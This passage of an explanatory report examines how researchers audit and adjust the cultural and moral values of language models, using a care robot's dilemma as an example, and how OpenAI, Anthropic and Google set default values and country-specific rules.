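Ng and Kasneci then checked whether the models favoured the young, for example, more often in countries where Moral Machine players had favoured them more strongly. Four countries make six pairs. A pair scores +1 if the model's answers put the two countries in the same order as the players' answers did, −1 if they reverse the order and 0 if there is a tie. Kendall's τ is the sum of these scores divided by six. With four pairs in the same order, one reversed and one tied, τ is (4 − 1)/6 = 0.5.

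Across all the choices, τ was 0.086, close to the zero a model would get by ignoring the country. Mistral Large scored highest at 0.315, while GPT-4o scored 0.009 and DeepSeek R1 −0.051. In just over half the combinations of model, scenario, country and prompt, the model made the same choice all 100 times. Adding examples of a country's tendencies to the prompt raised τ to 0.319, though it made the models less sensitive to country in the dilemmas about group size.

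The test is stricter than it looks because Ng and Kasneci took their country scores from the Moral Machine website, which stretches its scales and so exaggerates small differences. On sparing more lives, Japan scores 0 and the United States 0.68, but the range of the raw AMCEs implies that Japanese players spared the larger group in roughly 70% of their choices and Americans in roughly 77%. Even if a model reproduced those two rates exactly, a test with 100 repeats in each language would put the countries in the wrong order about one time in eight.

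A robot that always helps the larger group in both countries does not reflect the seven-point difference between them. Its larger error is that it is 23 to 30 points more one-sided than the players in either country. Ng and Kasneci treat such rigidity as a risk even when a model's choices follow the local majority. They also acknowledge that preferences about fatal crashes may not carry over to decisions about therapy sessions.

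The differences between models matter more in practice. In the American dilemmas about status, DeepSeek R1 favoured the person of higher status in 3% of its choices and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite in 90%, so a hospital could reverse its robot's priorities by changing supplier. GPT-4o's choices also differed between settings. It tended to help the homeless patient before the chief executive, but usually rebooked a celebrity's ticket before an ordinary traveller's. Each setting had only one scenario about status, so the cause could be the setting or some detail of the story.

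### How much the format matters

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) is the strongest challenge to these audits. Khan and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 of the questions that Durmus and colleagues had collected. They then reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text, neither of which changes the meaning of a question.

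The answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries' answers to the same questions, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. One step on a four-point question is 0.333, so a model's answers shift by about that much if they move one step in the same direction on about a third of the questions. An auditor who used only one order could therefore place a model near the wrong country.

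Khan and colleagues also tested preferences indirectly. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in pairs, for example one version with an individualist tone and one with a collectivist tone, and had the five models rate them. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before rating changed several results sharply, most of all the preference between long-term and short-term orientation. Assigning it the role of hiring manager, job applicant or career coach also changed the results on some dimensions. Changing the rating scale between four, five and six points had little effect, and the results for power distance hardly changed under any of these variations.

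Mazeika and colleagues had found that GPT-4o appeared to value lives in some countries above lives in others. In another test, Khan and colleagues got a similar ranking when they offered GPT-4o four options, each of which favoured one country over another. When they added a fifth option, "no preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. The lack of such an option was also a weakness of the original Moral Machine.

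A forced choice is still the relevant test for a robot that can help only one person at a time and must decide whom to help first, provided the auditor also varies the order of the options. But such a test does not show that the model ranks the worth of nations when it is not forced to choose.

Some models change their answers even when the wording of a question stays the same. In the European study, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times on 77% of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15%. Moore, Deshpande and Yang found in 2024 that models were relatively consistent on questions about values, so consistency varies with the model and the test.

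Khan and colleagues accept that the results of cultural value audits may hold in narrow circumstances, and they don't claim that the audits are invalid. They recommend that researchers publish their plans before running an audit, which makes it harder to pick the format that gives the most striking result. Averaging over both orders of the options would also remove much of the error caused by option order.

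The broad tilt towards secular and self-expressive values is probably real, because it appears with different questionnaires, models and research teams. A claim that a model's values are closer to Denmark's than to those of the Netherlands deserves much less confidence. Auditors also cannot safely generalise from a few topics. When Khan and colleagues grouped countries by only one or two of Hofstede's six dimensions, the groups matched those based on all six little better than chance, for both people and models.

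### Do survey answers predict advice?

People seldom ask a chatbot to rate obedience on a five-point scale, but they do ask for advice on problems such as a disagreement with their mother. Wightman and colleagues concede that multiple-choice answers are an imperfect measure of values. They cite *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025), which criticizes such answers for not representing how models normally behave.

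*Il Post* notes that general questions usually get balanced, cautious answers, while persistent questioning can produce more categorical ones. When *The Washington Post* asked chatbots about the Italian prime minister Giorgia Meloni and her party's post-fascist past, most gave context and took no position, according to Mediafax. Mistral's model replied that a clear break with that past would help her democratic credibility. A survey that requires a numerical answer from each model would not show this difference.

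No single score for GPT-4o's attitude to status would predict both its choice about the homeless patient and its choice about the celebrity. Similarly, a high score for self-expression is a poor basis for predicting whether a model would accept Annie's refusal of her tablets, and none of the map's questions is about when a daughter should know about her mother's medicine.

The maker of Annie's robot would learn more by testing that case directly. An auditor could write it in Finnish, Japanese and English, vary the medicine and the daughter's role, reverse the order of the options, and count how often the model would message the daughter. With 400 runs of each version, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. If reversing the options changed the rate more than changing the country did, the maker should fix the model's sensitivity to order before adapting the robot to Finland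 or Japan.

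## Experiments in making a model answer for a country

The maker of Annie's robot may test a model on the case of the refused tablets and find that its default answers suit neither Finland nor Japan. Researchers have tried several ways of changing such answers, from adding a sentence to the prompt to retraining the model on local data. Whether an attempt succeeds depends partly on what the model should do when people in a country disagree.

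### Three targets and a country that splits 60/40

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described three ways for a model to serve people with different values. An Overton-pluralistic model sets out the range of reasonable answers to a question. A steerable model answers faithfully from a viewpoint that someone has specified. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

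Suppose 60% of people in a country think the robot should tell Annie's daughter about the tablets, and 40% think it should not. A researcher asks a model the question 1,000 times.

| What the model does | Answers | Chance of matching a random person's view |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the majority answer | 1,000 "tell", 0 "don't tell" | 60% |
| Samples at the country's rates | About 600 "tell", 400 "don't tell" | 52% |
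| Sets out the range | 1,000 answers that state both views | No single view to match |

The 52% is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4. Sampling reproduces the country's split, but it suits individual people slightly less often than the majority answer does. A robot that samples might also message Annie's daughter on Monday and not on Tuesday, for no reason Annie could discover. So sampling is a good target for simulating a survey but a bad one for a care robot. A range answer works well in a conversation, but it doesn't determine whether the robot should send the message.

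Steering works best when the viewpoint is definite, such as Annie's own instructions. If Finns split 60/40 on a question, there is no definite Finnish viewpoint, so a developer who steers a model towards Finland may get the majority answer or a caricature of it.

Models also have trouble sampling answers in the right proportions. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto found that models could describe a group's spread of opinion better than they could reproduce it one answer at a time (cited in Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026, *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*). A developer who wants answers split 60/40 may do better to have the model state the percentages and have an ordinary program draw answers at random in those proportions.

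### Five methods

The table lists the methods from the shallowest to the deepest.

| Method | What changes | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a country | One sentence of the prompt | None beyond what the model has already learned |
| Asking in the country's language | The language of the prompt | A sound translation |
| Supplying examples | The prompt, which now contains local answers or cases | A handful of answers from people in the country |
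| Fine-tuning | The model's internal weights | From about a thousand examples to more than 100,000 |
| Combining several models | Which models contribute to an answer, and how | Separate training data for each community |

Training a model on text in a country's language is a weak substitute for training it on text that reflects the country's moral norms. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe an experiment by Jinnai in which a model trained on English texts that reflected Japanese norms did better on Japanese morality than one trained on Japanese texts that reflected Western norms. Examples in the prompt supply some of this moral content without retraining. In Ng and Kasneci's audit of robots, such examples brought models closer to a country's Moral Machine players, though not on every kind of dilemma.

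*Modular Pluralism* (2024), by Shangbin Feng and colleagues, connects one large model to several small ones, each trained on texts from a different community. The large model can summarise the small models' comments, follow the one that fits a stated viewpoint, or weight their answers by each community's share of the population. One system can therefore pursue all three of Sorensen's targets, but someone still has to decide which communities get a model.

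### Naming a country: four models and 101 questions

Tao and colleagues found that cultural prompting usually helps, but they tested GPT models that are now old and used one style of prompt. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models on 101 World Values Survey questions. They used 13 combinations of language and country: Arabic for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco; English for Britain, Kenya and the United States; Spanish for Argentina, Colombia and Mexico; French for Canada; Hindi for India; Russian for Russia; and Chinese for China.

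Each question came in four versions. The first was the question alone, in the local language. The second began with a statement such as "I am from Jordan". The third told the model to answer as if it were from Jordan, and the fourth asked how someone from Jordan would answer.

Wedgwood and colleagues measured the gap between the model's answer and the survey answers of people in that country. For K options in order, with F(k) and G(k) as the shares of people's and the model's answers at or below option k, the formula is:

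gap = Σ |F(k) − G(k)| / (K − 1)

The gap runs from 0 (identical answers) to 1 (opposite ends of the scale). Unlike the Jensen–Shannon measure, it takes into account how far apart answers are on the scale. The baseline is the model's answer in English with no country named. The other columns show how much each version narrowed the gap, with a minus sign where it widened.

| Model | Baseline gap | Local language only | "I am from…" | Answer as if from… | Predict someone from… |
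|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.343 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.312 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.366 | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.317 | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language made three of the four models slightly worse. Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, and it cut GPT-5.4's gap by about a fifth. That change of 0.073 is still small, equal to about a fifth of one step on a four-point question. Gemini's result is less reliable than GPT-5.4's because it gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction questions, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4.

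Naming a country in the prompt changed the models' answers much more than it improved them. GPT-5.4's predictions differed from its baseline answers by 0.261 on average, but were only 0.073 closer than the baseline to people's answers. Someone who saw only that the answers changed when the prompt mentioned Jordan could easily overestimate how well the model predicted Jordanians' answers.

The 21,008 answers work out to one per model for each question, version and language-country pair. If a country splits 60/40, a single answer leaves a gap of 0.4 even when it matches the majority, however much the model has learned about the country. The experiment therefore shows whether an answer moved towards the middle of a country's opinion, but not whether the model could reproduce the spread of opinions.

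The countries whose predictions improved most, such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, were mainly those whose people differ noticeably from the models' defaults on religion or social values. GPT-5.4's predictions improved by only 0.010 for Britain, 0.018 for Canada and 0.025 for the United States. Qwen's got worse for all three, by 0.020, 0.030 and 0.012. For those countries, about 40% of Qwen's answers moved further from people's answers and only a quarter moved closer. Qwen made repeated errors on trust, corruption and democracy. Religion and science was the easiest subject area for all the models.

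Wedgwood and colleagues also tested three smaller models built for particular languages. On predictions for India, the Hindi model Airavata gained 0.031, about the same as Claude but far less than GPT-5.4, which gained 0.093. The Russian model YandexGPT-5-Lite gained 0.010, less than any of the four larger models. The Arabic model Jais got worse by 0.022, while the larger models gained between 0.036 and 0.121. The local models' smaller size could explain much of the difference, so the comparison is weak evidence against building them.

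The most realistic version for the care robot, "I am from Jordan", had the smallest effect of the three that named a country. This may not be a flaw, because a user who mentions her country has not asked for its typical opinion. Predicting what most Jordanians would say is also a different task from advising one of them. A robot that correctly predicts that most Jordanians would tell the daughter still needs an instruction about how to use that prediction.

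### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. It keeps the original weights W fixed and adds a correction, so the model uses W + (α/r)BA. B and A are tables of numbers with one side of length r, and α sets the strength of the correction. If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 table and r is 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

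Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned two models with LoRA, the Polish Bielik-11B and the smaller Chinese Qwen3-4B. They described 63 groups of people to each model by country, sex, age and education, and asked it 100 times per group how important God is in such a person's life, from 1 to 10. The groups came from China, the United States and Slovakia, which stood in for Poland because the latest World Values Survey has no Polish data. People's average answers were 2.8 in China, 6.7 in the United States and 6.4 in Slovakia. Before any training, Qwen's answers were furthest from those of the Chinese groups, with a gap of 0.436. It kept answering 7 or 8, whereas half of the Chinese respondents chose 1.

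For each model, they then picked the five groups it matched worst and trained it on those groups' answers to about 200 other questions, none about religion. Training took less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor. The table shows the average change in the gap on the question about God, where a negative number means the gap narrowed.

| Groups | Bielik, trained on five American groups | Qwen, trained on five Chinese groups |
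|---|---|---|
| The five training groups | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other American groups | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Other Chinese groups | +50.2% | +27.6% |
| Slovak groups | −10.4% | +1.6% |

Training narrowed Bielik's gap on all five target groups, from an average of 0.342 to 0.284, but made the model much worse at answering for Chinese people. Its five worst groups were all American before training and all Chinese people aged 50 or over afterwards. For Chinese men over 65 with little schooling, the gap more than tripled. The average change across all 58 groups outside the training was not statistically significant, so a developer who checked only that average would have missed the decline.

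Czolgowski and Iyasele take Bielik's success on a subject it wasn't trained on as evidence that it learned how particular Americans answer surveys in general. Their other results suggest a cruder explanation, because training pushed the answers up the scale for nearly everyone. This made them more accurate for Americans and Slovaks, who rate God as fairly important, and less accurate for the Chinese. A single test question can't separate the two explanations, but training another copy on shuffled answers would help.

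The training data also left out disagreement within groups, because each example gave only a group's most common answer. If a group splits 60/40 on a question, every example gives the majority's answer, and a model that fits the data perfectly will give that answer 100% of the time.

Using a separate correction for each group would keep training meant for Americans from worsening the model's answers for the Chinese. OpinionGPT, an earlier system that Czolgowski and Iyasele describe, has eleven such corrections, and the user chooses which to apply. In a care robot, someone would have to choose for Annie, and a wrong choice could leave her worse off than the untuned model would.

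### Local data: the Sri Lankan project

Survey answers are short and abstract. *LKValues* (Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues, 2026) used a survey only to choose a list of values, then trained models on situations from Sri Lankan news.

The researchers asked 205 volunteers about 51 candidate values and kept the 40 that more than half endorsed. Volunteers could answer in Sinhala, Tamil or English. The commercial model GPT-5-Mini matched news reports from 2009 to 2023 to these values and turned the reports into about 150,000 short scenarios, each with an explanation of how the situation supports a value. Google Translate produced the Sinhala versions. The researchers trained models from two families on 120,000 of the scenarios plus 50,000 general exercises in Sinhala.

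The test has 1,000 questions in both languages. Each presents two statements, and the model must say whether one, both or neither is justifiable. Sri Lankan students checked the questions. The table gives the share of correct answers before and after training.

| Model and method | Overall | English | Sinhala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, all weights | 61.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 92.5% | 49.1% → 80.1% |
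| Qwen3.5-4B, LoRA | 61.0% → 79.0% | 72.9% → 73.9% | 49.1% → 84.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, LoRA | 64.5% → 73.6% | 72.6% → 73.6% | 56.3% → 73.5% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B, LoRA | 73.4% → 56.9% | 81.3% → 73.0% | 65.5% → 40.8% |

The Qwen models improved greatly, but this may be due more to greater competence than to learned values. Before training, 18.2% of the 4B model's replies were not valid answers, and afterwards none were. If invalid replies counted as wrong, its accuracy on the valid ones was already about 75% (0.610/0.818), so learning to answer in the right format could account for roughly half of the 25-point gain. The general Sinhala exercises probably helped too. Comparing the model with a copy trained only on those exercises would show how much the 120,000 value scenarios added.

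Gemma-4-31B, a larger general model with none of this training, scored 95.3%. Telling models to judge by Sri Lankan rather than universal values made little difference. Both results suggest that the test mostly applies widely shared values, such as respect and responsibility, to local situations. Muthugala and colleagues do not claim that the values are unique to Sri Lanka. A model could therefore score very well without knowing how Sri Lankans differ from other people.

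The list of values has a more serious problem. Only 8% of respondents endorsed "anti-corruption", 11% "democracy" and 32% "peace", so all three fell short of the majority needed for inclusion. It is hard to believe that so few Sri Lankans care about corruption, since complaints about it helped drive a president from office in 2022. The wording is a more likely cause, as the team noticed that people who rated "political freedom" as unimportant endorsed the idea more strongly when a question described a situation. The team warns against reading the percentages as a measure of how much each value matters to society, but still used them to choose what the models would learn.

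The training data also leave out most conflicts between values, such as the one that arises when Annie refuses her tablets. Every explanation shows a situation supporting a value, and none shows two values in conflict. Although Tamil speakers could take part in the survey, the project has no training or test data in Tamil.

### Stereotypes and lost variety

A model that answers as people from a country can exaggerate what is distinctive about them or make them all alike. It can also do both at once, for example by portraying every Jordanian as devout.

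The clearest evidence of exaggeration concerns political roles and older models. In *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 judge 10,000 car-crash dilemmas while playing various kinds of people. They treated the nine AMCEs as coordinates and measured the distance between opposite roles. GPT-4o's answers as a conservative and as a progressive were 0.48 apart, the distance that would result if each of the nine preferences differed by 0.16, while conservative and progressive human players hardly differed. As a progressive, GPT-4o favoured people of low status, although human players in every group studied leaned towards high status.

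In the experiment by Wedgwood and colleagues, GPT-5.4 exaggerated some national differences and understated others. It greatly overstated how far Indians' trust in institutions exceeds the world average, missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported, and placed several low-trust countries too close to the middle. It also overstated Argentines' and Colombians' optimism about science. But it ranked countries by religiosity roughly correctly, perhaps because people write so much about how countries differ in religion. Roles other than nationality can also shift a model's answers. In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) gave five models an occupation but no country. The models gave more secular answers as auditors than as designers, though their answers for most occupations stayed in a broadly Western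 part of the cultural map.

To measure lost variety, researchers need to know how much people within a country vary. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), Yao, Hwang and colleagues recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, with over 150 in each country and a spread of ages, regions or ethnic groups. Their dataset, Re3Culture, contains the participants' answers to Schwartz's and Hofstede's questionnaires, more than 20,000 rules of behaviour that participants wrote for particular topics, and responses to over 6,000 concrete questions. They gave both their own view and what they thought their community expected.

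On Schwartz's values, demographic groups within a country differed by 0.306 on average, nearly as much as the countries did (0.354). Yao and colleagues then compared the full sample from each country with models simulating its people. General, regional and culturally fine-tuned models all came closer to the sample when told the country or a person's demographic details, but none matched it as well as a random subset of the country's own participants did. The simulated people also varied less than real ones and resembled adults aged 18 to 44 more than older adults. In Singapore, they resembled Chinese, Malay and Indian participants more than those from smaller groups such as Eurasians.

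A bias towards the young is a flaw in a robot meant for people Annie's age. The models' answers were also closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants themselves valued. A robot that relied on such a model for its idea of Korean or Japanese families might hold Annie's daughter to duties that neither she nor Annie believes in.

### From questionnaires to conversations

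Even a model that reproduced every survey answer might give advice that local people reject. Yao and colleagues tested how well questionnaires predict judgements by having participants rank the values that mattered in concrete situations. A person's answers to Schwartz's questionnaire predicted which of two values they would rank higher 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The true link may be stronger, because a language model translated participants' own words into Schwartz's categories, and its mistakes would pull the figure towards 50%. But priorities also changed with the subject, so a single setting for "Japanese conformity", for example, could not reproduce them. Averaged over the four countries, conformity outranked self-direction in questions about law and rights (0.201 against 0.153), while self-direction came far ahead in personal life choices (0.361 against 0.115).

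Language models chose the situations for these questions by predicting where cultures would differ, and participants then answered only the questions they rated as culturally important and distinctive. This selection makes the data well suited to finding where countries disagree, but the data would exaggerate how often they disagree.

Training a model on the answers people prefer avoids questionnaires, but people often choose answers for reasons other than their values. Yao and colleagues sorted the reasons people gave for their choices in conversations about values and controversial subjects in the PRISM dataset. Only 11.4% of these reasons mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% accuracy. Asking people to rank the relevant values before they write an answer gives a clearer signal, though a modest one. A language model judged 95.3% of the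 written answers consistent with the writers' rankings, but still judged 84.5% consistent after the researchers had swapped the top two values.

Skill in one format may not carry over to another. After the Sri Lankan training, Aya-Expanse wrote the best English explanations of any model in the project's free-form test, but its multiple-choice accuracy fell by 16 points. Muthugala and colleagues attribute the drop partly to training the model on explanations and then testing it on multiple-choice questions. Testing in only one of the two formats would have been misleading.

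Survey data also go out of date. The latest round of the World Values Survey ran from 2017 to 2022, so a model that matches it perfectly in 2026 may reproduce opinions up to nine years old. Views of new technology change faster than basic values. The share of Americans who are mainly concerned about AI has risen 15 points since 2021. With answers reduced to "mainly concerned" or not, that rise is a gap of 0.15 on the measure Wedgwood and colleagues used, twice the largest average gain they got from naming a country.

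### What would count as success

The right test depends on what the model is meant to do. For a distributional model, researchers should ask each question many times and compare the spread of answers with the country's, since a 60/40 split and a 90/10 split have the same majority answer. If an answer presents a range of views, readers from both camps should judge whether it states theirs fairly. For a steerable model, people who hold the viewpoint should judge whether they recognise it as their own. A caricature can be worse here than an ordinary mistake because it sounds so confident.

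Test questions should be new to the model, because World Values Survey results are public and a model trained on them may be reproducing published figures. Czolgowski and Iyasele were right to keep religion out of the training and use it for the test, but one question in three countries is too small a test. A stronger version would hold back several whole subjects and add questions that pollsters first asked after the model's training ended.

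The same report should include results for other countries, broken down by group, and identify the group with the worst results. It should also include results on ordinary tasks, because a Finnish version of the robot that handles family situations better but misreads a dosage is no improvement.

Comparing the model with a sample of people makes its scores easier to interpret. If 30 randomly chosen Finns represent the rest of Finland better than the tuned model does, its maker would learn more by asking 30 Finns. The Re3Culture results suggest that such a sample still usually does better than the model, at least in the four countries covered.

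People from the country should also judge whole conversations, without knowing which model produced them. They should say separately whether an answer reflects what people there think and whether they would want a robot to give it to them. Suppose Finnish raters prefer the tuned robot's handling of the tablets in 60 of 100 comparisons. The margin of error is about 10 points, so the tuned version may be no better than the original. With 400 comparisons, the margin falls to about 5 points, so the same 60% would show a real preference. The maker would then have to check who preferred the original. If they are mostly women over 80 who live alone, the tuning has failed the people who will live with the robot.

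## How developers and states have set values for models in use

Few robot makers train their own language model. The maker of Annie's robot would probably rent one from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose staff have already chosen its default values. The staff sometimes consult the public first, and a government sometimes makes part of the decision.

### Anthropic's public constitution

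Anthropic trains its models using a constitution, a written set of principles. In the original method, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers using the principles, and a model then judges which of two answers follows them better. Anthropic can therefore change the training by changing the principles, without collecting new human ratings.

Anthropic and a non-profit organisation, the Collective Intelligence Project, tried letting the public write the principles (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region, leaving out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates,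 nonsense, insults and anything a constitution could not achieve, such as making the model report crimes, which left 275 statements.

To choose among these statements, a program sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns. A statement's score was the share of group A that agreed with it multiplied by the share of group B that did. Suppose group A contains 80% of the participants. If 98% of A and 70% of B agree with a statement, it has 92% support overall but scores only 0.69. A statement with 85% support in A and 86% in B has less support overall, about 85%, but scores 0.73. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second would enter the constitution. The rule protects the smaller group, but it leaves out some statements that most participants want.

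The researchers set the cut-off so that the public's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. This made the two easier to compare, but it also means the participants didn't decide how much disagreement would exclude an idea.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution. The public's model showed less bias than the other on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. When asked about contentious topics, it tended to reframe them positively where a model might otherwise refuse to answer. The team had no direct measure of how closely a model follows its constitution, so the results are good evidence that the public's principles did not make the model worse, but weaker evidence that the model followed them.

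The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights. All the participants were American, so the experiment can't show whether people in Japan or Finland would have written a different constitution.

### OpenAI asks people in 19 countries

OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

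Without having read the Spec, each participant received between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, ranked four possible answers to each and gave reasons. The model GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with its ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

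The 80% agreement partly reflects the model that did the ranking. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Its rankings might have matched people's fairly often even without the Spec. Running the model again without the document would show how much of the agreement the Spec accounts for.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed rules. In the first, a model looked for patterns, drafted changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the ranking closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method had missed this preference.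 OpenAI did not ask the participants to approve the finished proposals from either method.

Staff then reviewed the proposals, taking into account risks that participants had not been asked to weigh. Two secondary accounts, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), agree on these outcomes:

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
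| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whichever politician or party it concerns | Adopted | Clarifies the existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Refused | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Needs more research and safeguards |

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* confirm that the Spec of 12 September 2025 included improvements based on the exercise. The participants' clearest success was therefore a change of wording, while OpenAI put off or turned down two changes that many of them wanted. The refusal is defensible, because someone who ranks a single leaflet addressed to one voter can't easily judge the effect of a campaign sending out a million different ones. But if staff can set aside a popular request on such grounds, the exercise is a consultation in which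 the company still makes the decisions.

In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues released the criteria that participants had written or rated for 986 of the prompts (*CoVal*, 2026). One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to cover only the economics and leave out religion, while others wanted it to include the Islamic context. A shortened version of the data keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. For the Senegal prompt, these included a neutral tone and a mention of gender equality, but not the Islamic context. OpenAI names South Africa and Kenya among the participants' countries but doesn't mention Senegal, so people there may have had little or no say.

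Hitzig and colleagues also tested whether the criteria predict which new answers people prefer. They scored each answer by the criteria it met. The scores predicted the group's average preferences better than individual ones. Given two answers, an individual preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, while everyone's averaged rankings matched the scores in about 75% of comparisons. OpenAI used the 2025 exercise to update a single set of defaults for everyone, though it suggested that later work could define several sets.

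### One rulebook with local settings

OpenAI's own staff write the Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and people from across the company, including its research, legal and policy teams, approve the final text. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) gave each instruction one of five levels of authority:

| Level | Who can override it |
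|---|---|
| Root | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI |
| Developer | A developer who builds on the model, by explicit instruction |
| User | A developer or user, by explicit instruction |
| Guideline | Anyone, even by implication, for instance through the context of the conversation |

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) explains how country-specific changes have to fit into this system. OpenAI wants models to use local languages and accents, respect local laws and reflect "cultural norms and values". In ChatGPT, localization may affect an answer's language or tone, but it can't change the substance or balance of the facts. If the law forces OpenAI to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. OpenAI also promises to mark anything it adds.

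Other limits apply to every use of the models, including uses that governments arrange. OpenAI will not allow its models to enable persecution or mass surveillance, or to be used to manipulate people or erode their participation in civic life. It calls these commitments red lines. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the October 2026 version of the Spec left them unchanged.

The promise about facts is easiest to apply to something like the date of a massacre. Annie's case is harder because two people can agree on every fact about her and her tablets and still disagree about whether the robot should tell her daughter. If OpenAI set the robot to tell the daughter in one country but not in another, it would not have changed the substance or balance of any facts.

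In a pilot in Estonia, OpenAI is adapting ChatGPT Edu, its version for schools and universities, to the national curriculum and local ways of teaching. OpenAI's statement about the pilot doesn't mention any change to the moral advice that pupils receive.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that it has five central values: faithfulness to what people intend, reducing harm, honesty and transparency, respect for people's ability to make their own choices, and care. The Spec also asks models to follow relevant social norms. OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style because the best style depends on the user, the language and the culture.

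The rule on objectivity is stricter. A user can ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model may not adopt one just because the user seems likely to prefer it. In an example from Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user who has described himself as a committed Democrat and asks about a Supreme Court decision should get both sides' arguments unless he has explicitly asked for a partisan view. By the same reasoning, a woman who mentions that she is from Jordan should not get a more religious answer to a contested question, although a test of cultural alignment would count the unadjusted answer as a failure.

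Other examples in the Spec concern confidences. In one, a user who has privately told ChatGPT that she is pregnant asks it to write to her colleagues about changing a restaurant. The message should mention only dietary restrictions. In another, an invitation to a friend's birthday should not reveal that he has stopped drinking. A robot that applied the same norm to Annie would keep quiet about her tablets in both Osaka and Cork, unless it was instructed otherwise or there was a serious danger. That may be the right default, but it is a moral choice about families that OpenAI has made for every country.

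CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated guidelines.

### Anthropic's and Google's rules on culture

Anthropic's 2023 constitution included several principles for choosing the answer least likely to offend people outside the West. The company's January 2026 constitution relies more on the model's judgement. Anthropic wants people of many traditions and worldviews to welcome Claude, and wants Claude to be wary of flattening the differences between them. On divisive political questions, Claude should give balanced information and usually withhold any opinion, but state well-established facts plainly even when they are unwelcome. thezvi sees a widening contrast between Anthropic's emphasis on character and OpenAI's emphasis on rules of action.

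In its 2018 AI principles, Google promised to respect the "cultural, social, and legal norms" of the countries where it operates. When it rewrote the principles in February 2025, it dropped that phrase and referred to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In its guidelines for the Gemini app, Google asks for a balanced range of views on contested political topics unless the user requests a particular one.

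All three companies make balance the default on politics in every country. Balance has moral content of its own. An answer that gives both sides on same-sex marriage may seem needlessly hesitant to a Swede and offensively permissive to a Pakistani, because most people in each country consider the matter settled. OpenAI's rules are easier for a robot maker to check because they specify who can change what. Anthropic's rules leave more room for an answer that suits a particular family, but they make that answer harder to predict.

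### China's core socialist values

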